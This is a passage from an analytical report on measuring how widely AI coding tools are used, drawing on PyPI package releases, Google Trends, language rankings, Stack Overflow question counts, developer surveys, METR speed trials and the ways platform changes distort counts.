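Floods of fake packages are easy to produce because publishing is free and a script can publish thousands of them. Some attackers register names that people are likely to type by mistake. Scikit-learn's maintainers kept a placeholder package called sklearn on PyPI, partly so that nobody malicious could take the name. As with GitHub's spam projects, a month's total depends on whether it includes fakes that the registry has since deleted. In 2014, npm cut its published package count by about 2% after noticing that the count still included spam it had removed, according to npm's *Numerically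 Precise Metrics*.

To avoid counting throwaway packages, Gallagher and Dimmendaal studied updates to software that people use. The first version of their study, from 3 March 2026, took the 1,500 packages with the most downloads in December 2025. The median package released five or six versions a year from 2018 to 2025. A revision nine days later covered 15,000 packages and grouped them by the year they first appeared. Packages that appeared after ChatGPT had a median of 13 releases in their first twelve months, compared with 6 for those from 2014. But the median had already reached 10 for packages from 2019, before modern AI coding tools, and the researchers think automated release systems may explain the trend just as well. Older packages also continued to release less often as they aged.

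Software about AI was the exception. Gallagher and Dimmendaal used a language model to classify packages by their descriptions, and its labels matched theirs for 93 of 100 packages. In the more popular half of the sample, AI packages created after ChatGPT's release had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, while other packages stayed at around 10.

The size of that gap depends on the method. In the first version, Gallagher and Dimmendaal reported about 55 releases a year for new AI packages in 2023, while the revision gives 20 for packages created that year. The first version scaled up partial years, so a package that appeared in November and released six versions by New Year counted as releasing 36 a year. Developers often publish a burst of fixes just after launch, so the scaling probably exaggerated the rate for new packages. The revision's larger sample may also have lowered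 the figure.

The researchers offer two explanations for the AI packages' speed. The packages' developers may be better at using AI, or investors' money may be paying for more hours of work. If skill were the only cause, less popular AI packages should have sped up as much, but they didn't. The growing share of AI packages in the sample also fits the investment explanation. Non-AI packages outnumbered AI packages by 6.5 to 1 among those created in 2021, but by only 1.7 to 1 among those created in 2024.

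Ranking packages by downloads may also contribute. Each release makes the copies on users' machines out of date, so a package updated weekly gets more downloads from the same people than one updated twice a year. Packages with frequent releases are therefore more likely to reach the top of the list. But this should affect packages on every subject, so it can't be the main reason that only those about AI stand out.

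### Was PyPI the right place to look?

Popular packages are a poor place to look for a surge in software output. They are often mature, and their users don't want a stable library to change every week. Developers who work faster might make larger releases, write better tests or clear old bug reports rather than release more often. AI may be most helpful to beginners making small tools for themselves or new mobile apps, which would not appear among PyPI's top 15,000 packages.

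The study is also better at ruling out large effects, such as a tenfold speed-up, than moderate ones. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI tools raised releases by 30% among developers who adopted them. If the maintainers of every popular package had adopted AI and sped up by that much, the median would have risen from 5 releases a year to 6.5. With partial adoption, the change would be too small to see in yearly medians that already move between 5 and 6.

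The most serious objection is that the data end in December 2025, before most of the growth in agent use seen in the code-host figures. Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note in April 2026 that PyPI had gained over 25,000 new packages in March, nearly twice as many as in March 2025, and wondered whether the increase would last.

*PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), by the developer of a program that scans PyPI for malware, also reports an increase. The number of versions published per week had risen 30% since 2025, which it attributes to AI. Together, the two figures suggest that more people are starting packages, while the maintainers of existing ones have sped up much less.

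Automated publishing can also distort these counts. One package, esdd-client, added 781 versions in two days in March. According to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), PyPI grew from 2.8 million versions in 2021 to 8.2 million in March 2026, an average of about 21,000 new versions a week. The 781 versions equal nearly 4% of that weekly average. Counting each package at most once a day would remove the problem.

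In the piwheels census, "mcp", short for Model Context Protocol, is the third most common word in package names, ahead of "python", although the protocol dates only from late 2024. Many of the new packages are therefore tools for AI models to use, which fits Gallagher and Dimmendaal's finding that the extra activity was in software about AI.

It is still unclear how much of the March jump is software that anyone will use. One check is to count how many of those packages later get a second version, since 29.3% of all PyPI packages have only one. Another is to count only downloads made by pip and uv, as Estève's figures for skore do. But separating real packages from malware may be getting harder. The scanner's developer found that many recent packages looked AI-written and set off false alarms because their code ran hidden or generated commands for no good reason, as malware often does. An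 analyst who removes every flagged package would also remove some of the AI-written software she is trying to count.

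## Search interest and question volume

Downloads, commits and pull requests record people working with software, while search engines and question-and-answer sites record people looking up a tool or asking for help when their code fails. Search and question data are free and go back more than a decade, so analysts often use them to chart the rise of a technology.

### What a Google Trends number is

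Google Trends is a website that charts interest in a search term over time. It doesn't show how many searches there were. According to Google, it takes a sample of searches, divides the number for the term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends*, a lesson for journalists, explains that the highest point on the graph sets the scale. If *s* is the term's share of searches in a given month and *s*ₘₐₓ is its highest share in the chosen window, the number for that month is

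100 × *s* / *s*ₘₐₓ.

The number can therefore fall while searches rise. Here is an invented coding tool whose maker launches a new version in July:

| Month | Searches for the tool | All searches | Share | Number on a chart ending in June | Number on a chart ending in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50,000 | 100 million | 0.05% | 100 | 20 |
| June | 60,000 | 150 million | 0.04% | 80 | 16 |
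| July | 375,000 | 150 million | 0.25% | – | 100 |

From January to June, searches for the tool rise by a fifth, but its search interest score falls by a fifth because searches for other things rise faster. The July launch then rescales January's score from 100 to 20, although January's searches haven't changed. An analyst who saved a chart in June can't add July's score to it, because the two are on different scales.

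Search interest is hardest to track for small tools. Google Trends shows 0 for terms that very few people search for, and the random noise Google adds to protect privacy is most visible when interest is low. An apparent sudden rise from zero may only mean that searches have passed the minimum Google Trends shows, or it may be noise.

Searches for a tool's name also include searches for other things with that name. Cursor is also the pointer on a screen, and Claude is also the first name of Monet and Debussy. Suppose that of every million searches, 100 contain "Claude", 40 of them about the AI. The next month a Monet exhibition opens, searches about other Claudes rise from 60 to 160, and those about the AI fall to 30. The total rises from 100 to 190, so the Trends number climbs from 53 to 100 while interest in the AI falls by a quarter. Choosing Google's topic for the AI instead of the word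 "Claude" should remove most of the Monet searches, but outsiders can't check how Google sorts searches into topics. Using the term "Claude Code" is more precise, but it misses everybody who types only "Claude".

### Attention and use

Even a clean search series measures attention, which can differ greatly from use. Suppose 1,000 developers read about a coding agent on launch day, search for it, and search again for installation instructions. They then run it from a terminal every day for a year without searching for it again. Search volume spikes in the first week and collapses, while the number of daily users goes from zero to 1,000 and stays there. The search chart would look the same if all of them had given up on the second day.

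Search interest tracks use better for products that people reach through search, such as a chatbot whose name they type into Google whenever they want its website. People don't usually open command-line tools and editors this way. Many things besides adoption also make people search, including outages, price rises and security scares. Google warns that a spike doesn't mean a topic is popular, only that many people searched for it for some unspecified reason.

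Google Trends leaves out the searches that Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews run internally to answer users' questions. If a user asks one question and the software runs six searches to answer it, Google Trends doesn't count those six.

### Two language rankings

PYPL and TIOBE rank programming languages by popularity. JuliaHub's *Thoughts on TIOBE's Language Ranking Methodology* explains that PYPL measures how often people search Google for tutorials on a language, while TIOBE measures how many results a search engine returns for it. Journalists often describe both as measures of search activity, which is accurate only for PYPL.

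For each language, TIOBE searches for the phrase "<language> programming" on Google, Amazon, Wikipedia, Bing and more than twenty other sites, then turns the hits into percentages. *TIOBE Index September 2026* (Ticong, 2026) reports a rating of 17.76% for Python, which is a share of these hits, not of programmers or code.

The exact search phrase matters a lot. In April 2024, TIOBE (2024) ranked Fortran, a language from the 1950s, 10th and TypeScript 48th. Sixteen months later, TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. TypeScript may have ranked low because programmers seldom write "TypeScript programming". TIOBE's list of the most requested changes included adding phrases such as "<language> development" and counting only pages added in the past year. Without that limit, pages written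 decades ago still count toward a language's ranking.

Overlap between search terms also complicates the counts. When a language has several names, TIOBE uses the largest count instead of the sum, because adding the counts would include some pages twice. Subtracting the overlaps properly would take 32,768 queries for a language with fifteen names.

Changes at the sites that TIOBE searches can move its ranking without any change among programmers. In May 2018, Google hits halved from the previous month after Google rebuilt its index, according to Dice's *TIOBE Claims Google Scrambled Its Programming Language Rankings* (2018). Scala went from 31st to 20th and Perl from 10th to 18th. In September 2025, Perl was back in 10th place, up from 27th a year earlier. According to Crouse's *TIOBE Programming Index News September 2025* (2025), TIOBE's chief executive, Paul Jansen, attributed the rise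 to the number of Perl books on Amazon, seven times as many as for Rust, but said he didn't know the underlying reason.

PYPL avoids these problems but mainly measures learners. A language that experienced engineers use all day without a tutorial will score low. The two rankings can also move in opposite directions. By February 2026, Python's TIOBE rating had fallen to 21.81% from a peak of 26.98% in July 2025, while its PYPL score was still rising and had reached 31.17%, according to ITdaily's *Programming Language Python Loses Popularity*. Both rankings can be accurate, since other languages may have gained pages faster while beginners still chose Python.

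AI makes both rankings harder to interpret. *TIOBE Index for March 2026* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Jansen defends page counts because they measure how much material about a language exists, and a language model would only draw on the same pages. That is a fair reason not to ask a chatbot for the ranking, but programmers who get their answers from a chatbot have less reason to write or visit those pages. PYPL scores are shares, so they would not change if nine in ten learners of every language switched from Google to a chatbot.

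### The collapse of Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, offers a simple count instead of a share, and anyone can query its database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the yearly totals:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
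| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*).

The decline in Stack Overflow questions began long before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly close questions as duplicates and newcomers are treated harshly. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. Saturation may also have contributed, since a programmer with a common problem could usually find an old answer among the site's 24 million questions.

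These causes can't explain most of the fall. From 2020 to 2022, questions declined by about 15% a year. At that rate, users would have asked about 820,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. For moderation to explain the difference, moderators would have had to become far harsher just as chatbots arrived.

Researchers have tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with similar sites. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where the model was less useful. Any cause that affected all of these sites, such as a slow year for the industry, should cancel out. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative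 to the others. The paper treats this as a lower bound, since some Russian and Chinese users got access anyway. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with programming communities on Reddit and finds no similar decline there, so the fall was not part of a general decline in online discussion among programmers.

The mix of questions changed as well. Sharma and Li studied 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, using the tags users attach to each one. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. This fits the idea that people took routine questions to ChatGPT and kept bringing unusual ones to the forum. Models have improved a lot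 since 2023, and the unusual questions have now mostly disappeared too.

The later decline in questions may also have been self-reinforcing. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). When experts leave, questions get worse answers or none, which gives even people who dislike chatbots a reason to stop asking. The same article reports that monthly questions have dropped by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's launch, but that figure must rest on older data, since the drop had reached about 99% by July 2026.

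Monthly question counts are now so small that they need care. For December 2025, PPC Land reports 3,314 questions, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* 3,862 and Cornelißen 4,166. The public database omits deleted questions, so a month's count should shrink over time, but Cornelißen's figure, which dates from October 2026, is higher than PPC Land's, which dates from August. The difference is unexplained and can reverse a trend. Between June and July 2026, questions rose by 34% in PPC Land's figures and fell by 31% in Cornelißen's.

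Stack Overflow's head of community disputes claims that the site is dying, arguing that its knowledge has not disappeared and that people now reach it differently, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). Question counts do omit people who read the site without asking questions, as well as AI models trained on its archive.

### When the technology replaces the behaviour

With most technologies, more users mean more public questions, because beginners get stuck and ask for help. AI breaks this link by answering the questions itself. Slashdot's *Will AI Mean Bring an End to Top Programming Language Rankings?* reports that IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine that ranks programming languages, found that weekly questions about those languages on the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow were 22% of their 2024 level in 2025. The magazine pointed out that programmers now have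 these conversations in private.

Question counts understate new technologies most, since these have no stock of old questions. Zig, a young language, ranks 58th by GitHub activity and 83rd by Stack Overflow tags, according to RedMonk (2026), whose ranking weights the two sources equally. RedMonk thinks Stack Overflow's decline probably hurts growing languages more than others. In 2025, its research director had already called half of the ranking's data "increasingly stale", with no public replacement, according to Slashdot's *RedMonk Ranks Top Programming Languages Over Time*. A framework with fifty questions in 2026 may well have more users than one that had five thousand in 2014.

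One could try reading the series upside down, with falling questions as a gauge of rising AI use. Over the period when questions fell fastest this works roughly. They fell by 86% between 2023 and 2025, while the share of developers using AI tools in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which summarises its annual survey, went from 44% to 79%. But the size of the fall is misleading. Suppose programmers have *N* problems a month that they would once have posted, and AI now handles a share *a* of them. The number of questions is then

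*Q* = *N*(1 − *a*).

If developers stop asking questions once they adopt AI, raising adoption from 0% to 50% halves the number of questions, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. A chart of percentage changes shows both as the same drop, although the first involves 50 times as many developers.

If *N* had stayed the same since November 2022, when there were 109,120 questions, September's 969 would put *a*, the share of would-be forum questions that have gone elsewhere for any reason, at 99.1%. That share doesn't measure how much code AI writes, and the question count has almost no room left to fall, however much further AI use spreads.

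### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the standard example of a search signal that drifted away from what it was meant to measure. It estimated the percentage of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, a figure the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published with a delay of one to two weeks. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) tested 50 million common searches against the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that together matched them best. Google could then estimate the current level of flu within about a day.

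Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the revised model's estimates were higher than the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's.

Lazer and colleagues suggest two main causes. With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points, some searches were bound to match past flu seasons by coincidence, perhaps because they were also common in winter. Google had also changed its search engine, first by suggesting related searches and then by showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led healthy people to make more flu searches. Search volume for coding tools can change for similar reasons, such as a launch that makes people curious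 or a search page that answers their question.

The search data were still useful in combination with the official figures. Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the current flu level, and measured the average error in percentage points of doctor visits:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Projection from older CDC reports | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

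Old official data alone gave more accurate estimates than the search data, but adding the search data cut the remaining error by a quarter. Each new CDC report shows how far off the search-based estimates have been, so the combined model can correct for the drift.

Correcting a weekly search series for coding agents in the same way requires an equally regular count of users. The CDC published its figures every week, but OpenAI has published only two comparable user totals for Codex, from March and June 2026.

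## Developer surveys

Developer surveys are the closest equivalent to the CDC's flu figures, because no vendor publishes a weekly count of the people who use its coding agent.

Surveys can cover work that leaves no public trace, such as pasting a chatbot's code into a private project at work. Respondents can also explain what limits their use of AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 28% agreed that their company's security rules kept them from using AI agents, and 53% agreed that cost was a barrier. Counting the marks that agents leave in code can't distinguish a company that bans agents from one whose developers have turned the marks off. Surveys can measure trust too, which code doesn't show. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 30% of respondents trusted AI only a little or not at all, although about 90% used it at work.

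### Three surveys of developers

Since 2011, Stack Overflow has run an annual survey of people who write code. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the training company Ardan Labs, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work.

JetBrains, which makes code editors, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was used by 39% of developers, GitHub Copilot by 21% and Codex by 16%. JetBrains released its full annual report in late November. DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that the annual report had a sample of 28,945 and that 96% of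 employed developers use some AI tool at work.

DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and run software, collected nearly 5,000 survey responses between 13 June and 21 July for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025). TechTarget (2025) reports that 90% of respondents used AI, up from 76% in 2024, though one version of the report, Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), gives the figure as 95%.

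### Who answers

Anyone can take the Stack Overflow survey. The company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Most people who used to ask questions on the site have stopped, many because they now ask a chatbot, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest AI users. Developers with strong feelings about AI may also be more likely to respond, however.

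The mix of respondents also changes from year to year. The 2025 survey had about 49,000 respondents, based on the 33,662 people (68.7% of the total) who answered the question about AI use. The 2026 total was 37% lower, and only about 14,400 people answered the question on attitudes to AI. The share of respondents who freelance or otherwise work alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) suggests that agents may be helping people start one-person businesses. Some of the rise could also have occurred because employees dropped out of the survey faster than freelancers.

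JetBrains does more to correct its sample. Its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) recruited people through social media advertisements, the company's own channels and referrals. JetBrains collected at least 300 responses from outside its own channels in each of 19 regions. It then weighted respondents to match its estimates of the developer population by region, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. It also multiplied its customers' share by 0.9 because it suspected they were still more willing to respond than other developers.

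Weighting can't correct for a trait whose true frequency nobody knows, such as enthusiasm for AI. Suppose a region has 1,000 developers, 600 of whom use agents. If 10% of the users and 5% of the non-users click on an advertisement for the survey, the sample has 60 users and 20 non-users, and agent use appears to be 75% instead of 60%. If the two groups have the same mix of languages and employers, weighting by language and employer doesn't change the 75%.

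Even a randomly invited sample can be unrepresentative if few people respond. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in August 2026 and received 355 responses (8.9%). Among those who answered the question, 89.1%, or about 295 people, said that AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit". If everyone who didn't answer disagreed, the true share among the 4,000 would be 7%, and if they all agreed, it would be 99%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the responses alone can't narrow the range.

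### What the question asks

The adoption rate a survey reports depends on which answers are counted. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The company's headline figure was 84%, which covers people "using or planning to use" the tools. Without the 5.3% who only planned to use them, the share is 78.5%, including 47.1% who used them daily.

In 2026 the company asked instead about use "in your role at work" and had people choose types of tool from a list, so the apparent rise from 79% to 83% compares answers to different questions. Restricting the question to work probably lowered the figure by leaving out hobby projects, while the list probably raised it by reminding people of tools they had forgotten. The 2026 survey also dropped the option to describe oneself as a developer by profession, so Our World in Data instead counts as professionals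 the people who say that writing code is a primary part of their job.

Survey percentages can also be shares of different groups. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents used them daily. If that group included all of the 83% who use any AI tool, about 61% of respondents would use assistants or agents daily. Stack Overflow also writes on the survey's front page that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. The company's chart indicates that this is a share of daily users, so the figure for all respondents is probably closer to half.

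The most misleading comparison was about trust. Stack Overflow reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the answer options had changed. In 2025, they ranged from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026, the most popular option, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A developer who checks everything might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and this option in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2025 figures were already hard to compare with those of 2024, because Stack Overflow had added a neutral option.

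Differing definitions also explain part of the gap between surveys. A small Stack Overflow survey in April 2026 found that 59% of respondents used AI agents at work, while JetBrains reported 90% weekly use a month or two later. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey defined agents as autonomous software that needs "minimal to no direct human intervention", so someone who approves each of Claude Code's edits might reasonably say they don't use agents. JetBrains counted local and cloud coding agents in any form. It also surveyed only professionals, whereas Stack Overflow's sample included students and academics.

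Differences in survey wording can affect answers even within one company. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) analysed 98 interviews with members of eleven teams. On the standard form, 36 of 65 people (55%) rated their frequency of AI use at 4 or 5. In the one team that used a form with differently worded ratings, 31 of 33 (94%) did. That team may have used AI more, but the scores can't separate higher use from the effect of the wording. Verì therefore treats the combined figure of 68% as secondary.

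Asking how much code AI writes is harder still. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked respondents what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents", written by them "with some AI assistance", and written without any. The averages were 47%, 38% and 27%, which total 112%. The answer options are partly responsible. A developer whose true shares are 5%, 25% and 70% would choose 1–20%, 21–40% and 61–80%. JetBrains counts each range at its midpoint, which gives 10.5%, 30.5% and 70.5%, or 111.5% in total. The averages are still useful for comparing groups. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript put the agent-written share at 54–55%, and C and C++ developers wrote 38% of their code by hand. But few people know what share of last month's code came from an agent, so most must be guessing.

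Some respondents may also skew their guesses about their own AI use. Developers hear constantly that they must adopt AI or fall behind, so it can be embarrassing to say they don't use it. Managers who have told their staff to use agents have an extra reason to say yes. In the April survey, 50% of senior executives and 52% of architects reported using agents daily, compared with 40% of developers, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). The executives' figure may be accurate, since they have plenty of uses for agents besides code. Other respondents may understate their use. Of the 65 people who used Verì's standard form, 59 either didn't know of a company policy on AI or found its details unclear, and people unsure whether AI is allowed may keep quiet about using it.

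Survey researchers can use a list experiment to measure pressure to give a certain answer. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three plus "I used a coding agent last week". If the averages are 1.4 and 2.1, about 70% used an agent, and no one had to say whether they did. If 85% of the same population say yes when asked directly, about 15 points come from pressure. The method needs large samples because the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of noise.

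### Developers compared with everyone else

Two American surveys start from random samples instead of volunteers. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws on about 1.2 million businesses and asks about the previous two weeks. Gallup surveys employees in all occupations each quarter from a panel it recruits at random. The table uses 2025 figures because DORA, Stack Overflow, Gallup and the Census Bureau all ran surveys that year.

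| Survey | Who is in it | What counts as a yes | Share | What moves the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Technology professionals who chose to respond | Uses AI at work | 90% | An occupation where AI is unusually useful; any frequency counts |
| Stack Overflow | Volunteers who write code, including students | Uses AI tools or plans to | 84% | Includes intentions |
| Stack Overflow | The same | Uses AI tools daily | 47% | Leaves out occasional users |
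| Gallup, third quarter | US employees in all jobs | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% | Most jobs involve no programming |
| Gallup, third quarter | The same | Uses AI daily | 10% | Both of the above |
| Census Bureau, autumn | US businesses with employees | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10% | Counts firms, not people; leaves out much office use |

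The Census figure is low partly because a bakery with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Suppose 90 firms have five employees each and ten have 500, and only the ten large ones use AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 92% of employees work for a firm that does. The figure also depends on how the question is worded. In late 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services, and the share rose from about 10% to about 17% within a few weeks. An analyst who missed the change could mistake this for rapid adoption.

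A random sample of developers would be better evidence than either, but the general surveys include too few programmers to tell us much about them. Gallup's figure for daily use and Stack Overflow's can both be right, because developers are a small part of the workforce. The gap between them shows why nobody should use a developer survey to estimate AI use in the whole economy.

### Felt speed and measured speed

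Developer surveys are much weaker evidence of whether AI makes people faster than of whether they use it. A developer knows whether she opened Claude Code this morning, but to know whether it saved time, she has to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it.

Over 80% of DORA's respondents in 2025 believed that AI had raised their productivity, according to Google Cloud (2025). Stack Overflow reported that 52% of its respondents saw a positive effect on their productivity, but it had asked them only whether AI had changed how they did their development work over the previous year. Someone whose work had changed for the worse could truthfully answer "yes, to a great extent". Stack Overflow asked agent users more directly, and 69% agreed that agents had increased their productivity, while only 17% agreed that agents had improved collaboration within their team.

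In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with its measured effect. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, mostly Cursor with the Claude models of the time. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, describes the study as the first independent randomised trial in the literature it covers.

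The slowdown estimate is now out of date. It came from sixteen people using early-2025 tools on code they already knew, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more for interpreting surveys, because they were experts estimating their own work soon after doing it. Screen recordings suggested one reason for the misjudgement. With AI, the developers spent less time typing and searching and more time prompting, waiting and checking, which may feel easier even when it takes longer.

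METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones. The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considered both estimates unreliable and probably too low.

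METR's experiment was difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. If she submits only the other six, the experiment will show no effect, although AI would cut her total from ten hours to eight. METR had also reduced its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't easily say how long any one task took.

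METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much. So no current measurement of the gap between felt and actual speed is as clean as the one from 2025. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that they find it valuable, but the participants in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

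Company records give another reason to be cautious about developer surveys. According to *Vibe Coding*, a panel of 22,000 developers kept by the analytics company Faros AI showed gains for individuals in May 2026, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. A developer who finishes her part sooner will report a gain even if a colleague has to spend longer reviewing it.

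### Using surveys and telemetry to check each other

Surveys can help explain unexpected changes in platform data. When Claude Code's npm downloads dropped in spring 2026, Amplifying attributed the drop to the switch to Anthropic's own installer. JetBrains found that the share of professional developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% in May–July, which fits that explanation much better than a loss of users. JetBrains also found 2.4 times as many people using Claude Code as Codex. By November, npm recorded nearly twice as many downloads for Codex as for Claude Code, so Codex either gained users very quickly after July or, as its file naming suggests, gets more downloads per user.

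Telemetry can correct surveys in turn. According to Robbes and colleagues, a study by Ziegler and colleagues combined usage records with survey answers for about 2,000 Copilot users and found that the fraction of Copilot's suggestions people accepted best predicted how productive they felt. This links perceived productivity to something a tool can log, though it doesn't show that the people who felt productive were finishing more. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared two years of editor logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62 professionals. The survey respondents reported higher productivity and little other change, but in the logs, AI users wrote and deleted much more code.

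The most useful way to combine surveys with platform data would be to estimate the disclosure rate, the share of AI-assisted commits that are marked as such. A researcher could draw a random sample of recent public commits and ask the developers who wrote the unmarked ones whether AI helped with that change. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 commits are marked, and the researcher gets replies about 400 of the other 940. If developers say that AI helped with 160 of those 400, and the commits without replies are similar, then AI helped with about 376 of the unmarked commits and 436 in all. The disclosure rate is 60 ÷ 436, or about 14%.

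The weak point is again the people who don't reply:

| AI-assisted share among the 540 commits without a reply | AI-assisted commits in total | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 328 | 18% |
| 40% | 436 | 14% |
| 60% | 544 | 11% |

Even so, a range of 11% to 18% would be far narrower than any range based on marks alone. Asking about one recent commit also means people don't have to estimate a whole month's work. Repeating the same survey every few months would show whether a rise in the marked share came from more AI use or more disclosure.

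*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) finds that 17% of developers who disclose a disability, and 20% of others, had mentioned an AI tool in at least one commit message. The paper warns that these aren't adoption rates, and they are far below the 83% in Stack Overflow's survey. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), all eight mainstream scientific Python projects sampled ask contributors to disclose AI use in pull requests, yet in the median project only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. The median was 0.43% among eleven quantum computing projects, three of which ask for disclosure. Asking may raise disclosure, but contributors who think a maintainer will reject AI-written code have a reason not to disclose it, which they would not have in an anonymous survey. Individual habits also matter a lot, since a single maintainer in one project made 1,107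 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

Until someone runs a matched survey, the disclosure rate can only be estimated by dividing figures from different populations. JetBrains' respondents said that agents wrote 47% of their code in mid-2026 and that they wrote 27% themselves without AI, so AI helped write about 73%. In the critical open-source packages, 5.32% of July's commits carried a mark of AI use. If the packages' maintainers used AI as much as JetBrains' respondents, the disclosure rate would be about 7% for all AI-assisted code, or 11% for code written entirely by agents. Many of those maintainers are volunteers looking after old, stable code, so they may use AI less. If they used it half as much, both rates would double.

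## Platform changes, missing data and seasonality

Repeating a survey or a count every month shows a change in AI use only if each month's figure measures the same thing. To check this, it helps to write the count as a product of four parts:

recorded count = trend × season × recording × noise.

The trend is the slow movement the analyst is looking for, such as agents taking on more of the work. The season is the regular effect of the time of year or week, scaled to average 1. Recording is the fraction of real activity that reaches the data, and it can jump when a platform changes its rules. Noise is everything that happens once. Suppose a count of marked commits rises from 1,000 in December to 1,250 in January. Any one of the four could be responsible:

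| Part that changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trend | Agents did a quarter more work |
| Season | December ran at 0.80 of the normal level, and January was normal |
| Recording | The data source caught 80% of commits in December and all of them in January |
| Noise | One project uploaded 250 old commits |

The two counts alone can't separate these. That takes dates of platform changes, older data, or a second source.

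### Gaps in the public record

On 30 January 2025, GitHub cut the history available through its event feed from 90 days to 30, according to GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed*. A program that collected events every two months would have missed none before the change and half afterwards, so its counts would have halved even if developers' activity had not changed. The change also affected GitHub's report on dormant users, which from the next day listed anyone inactive for 31 or more days.

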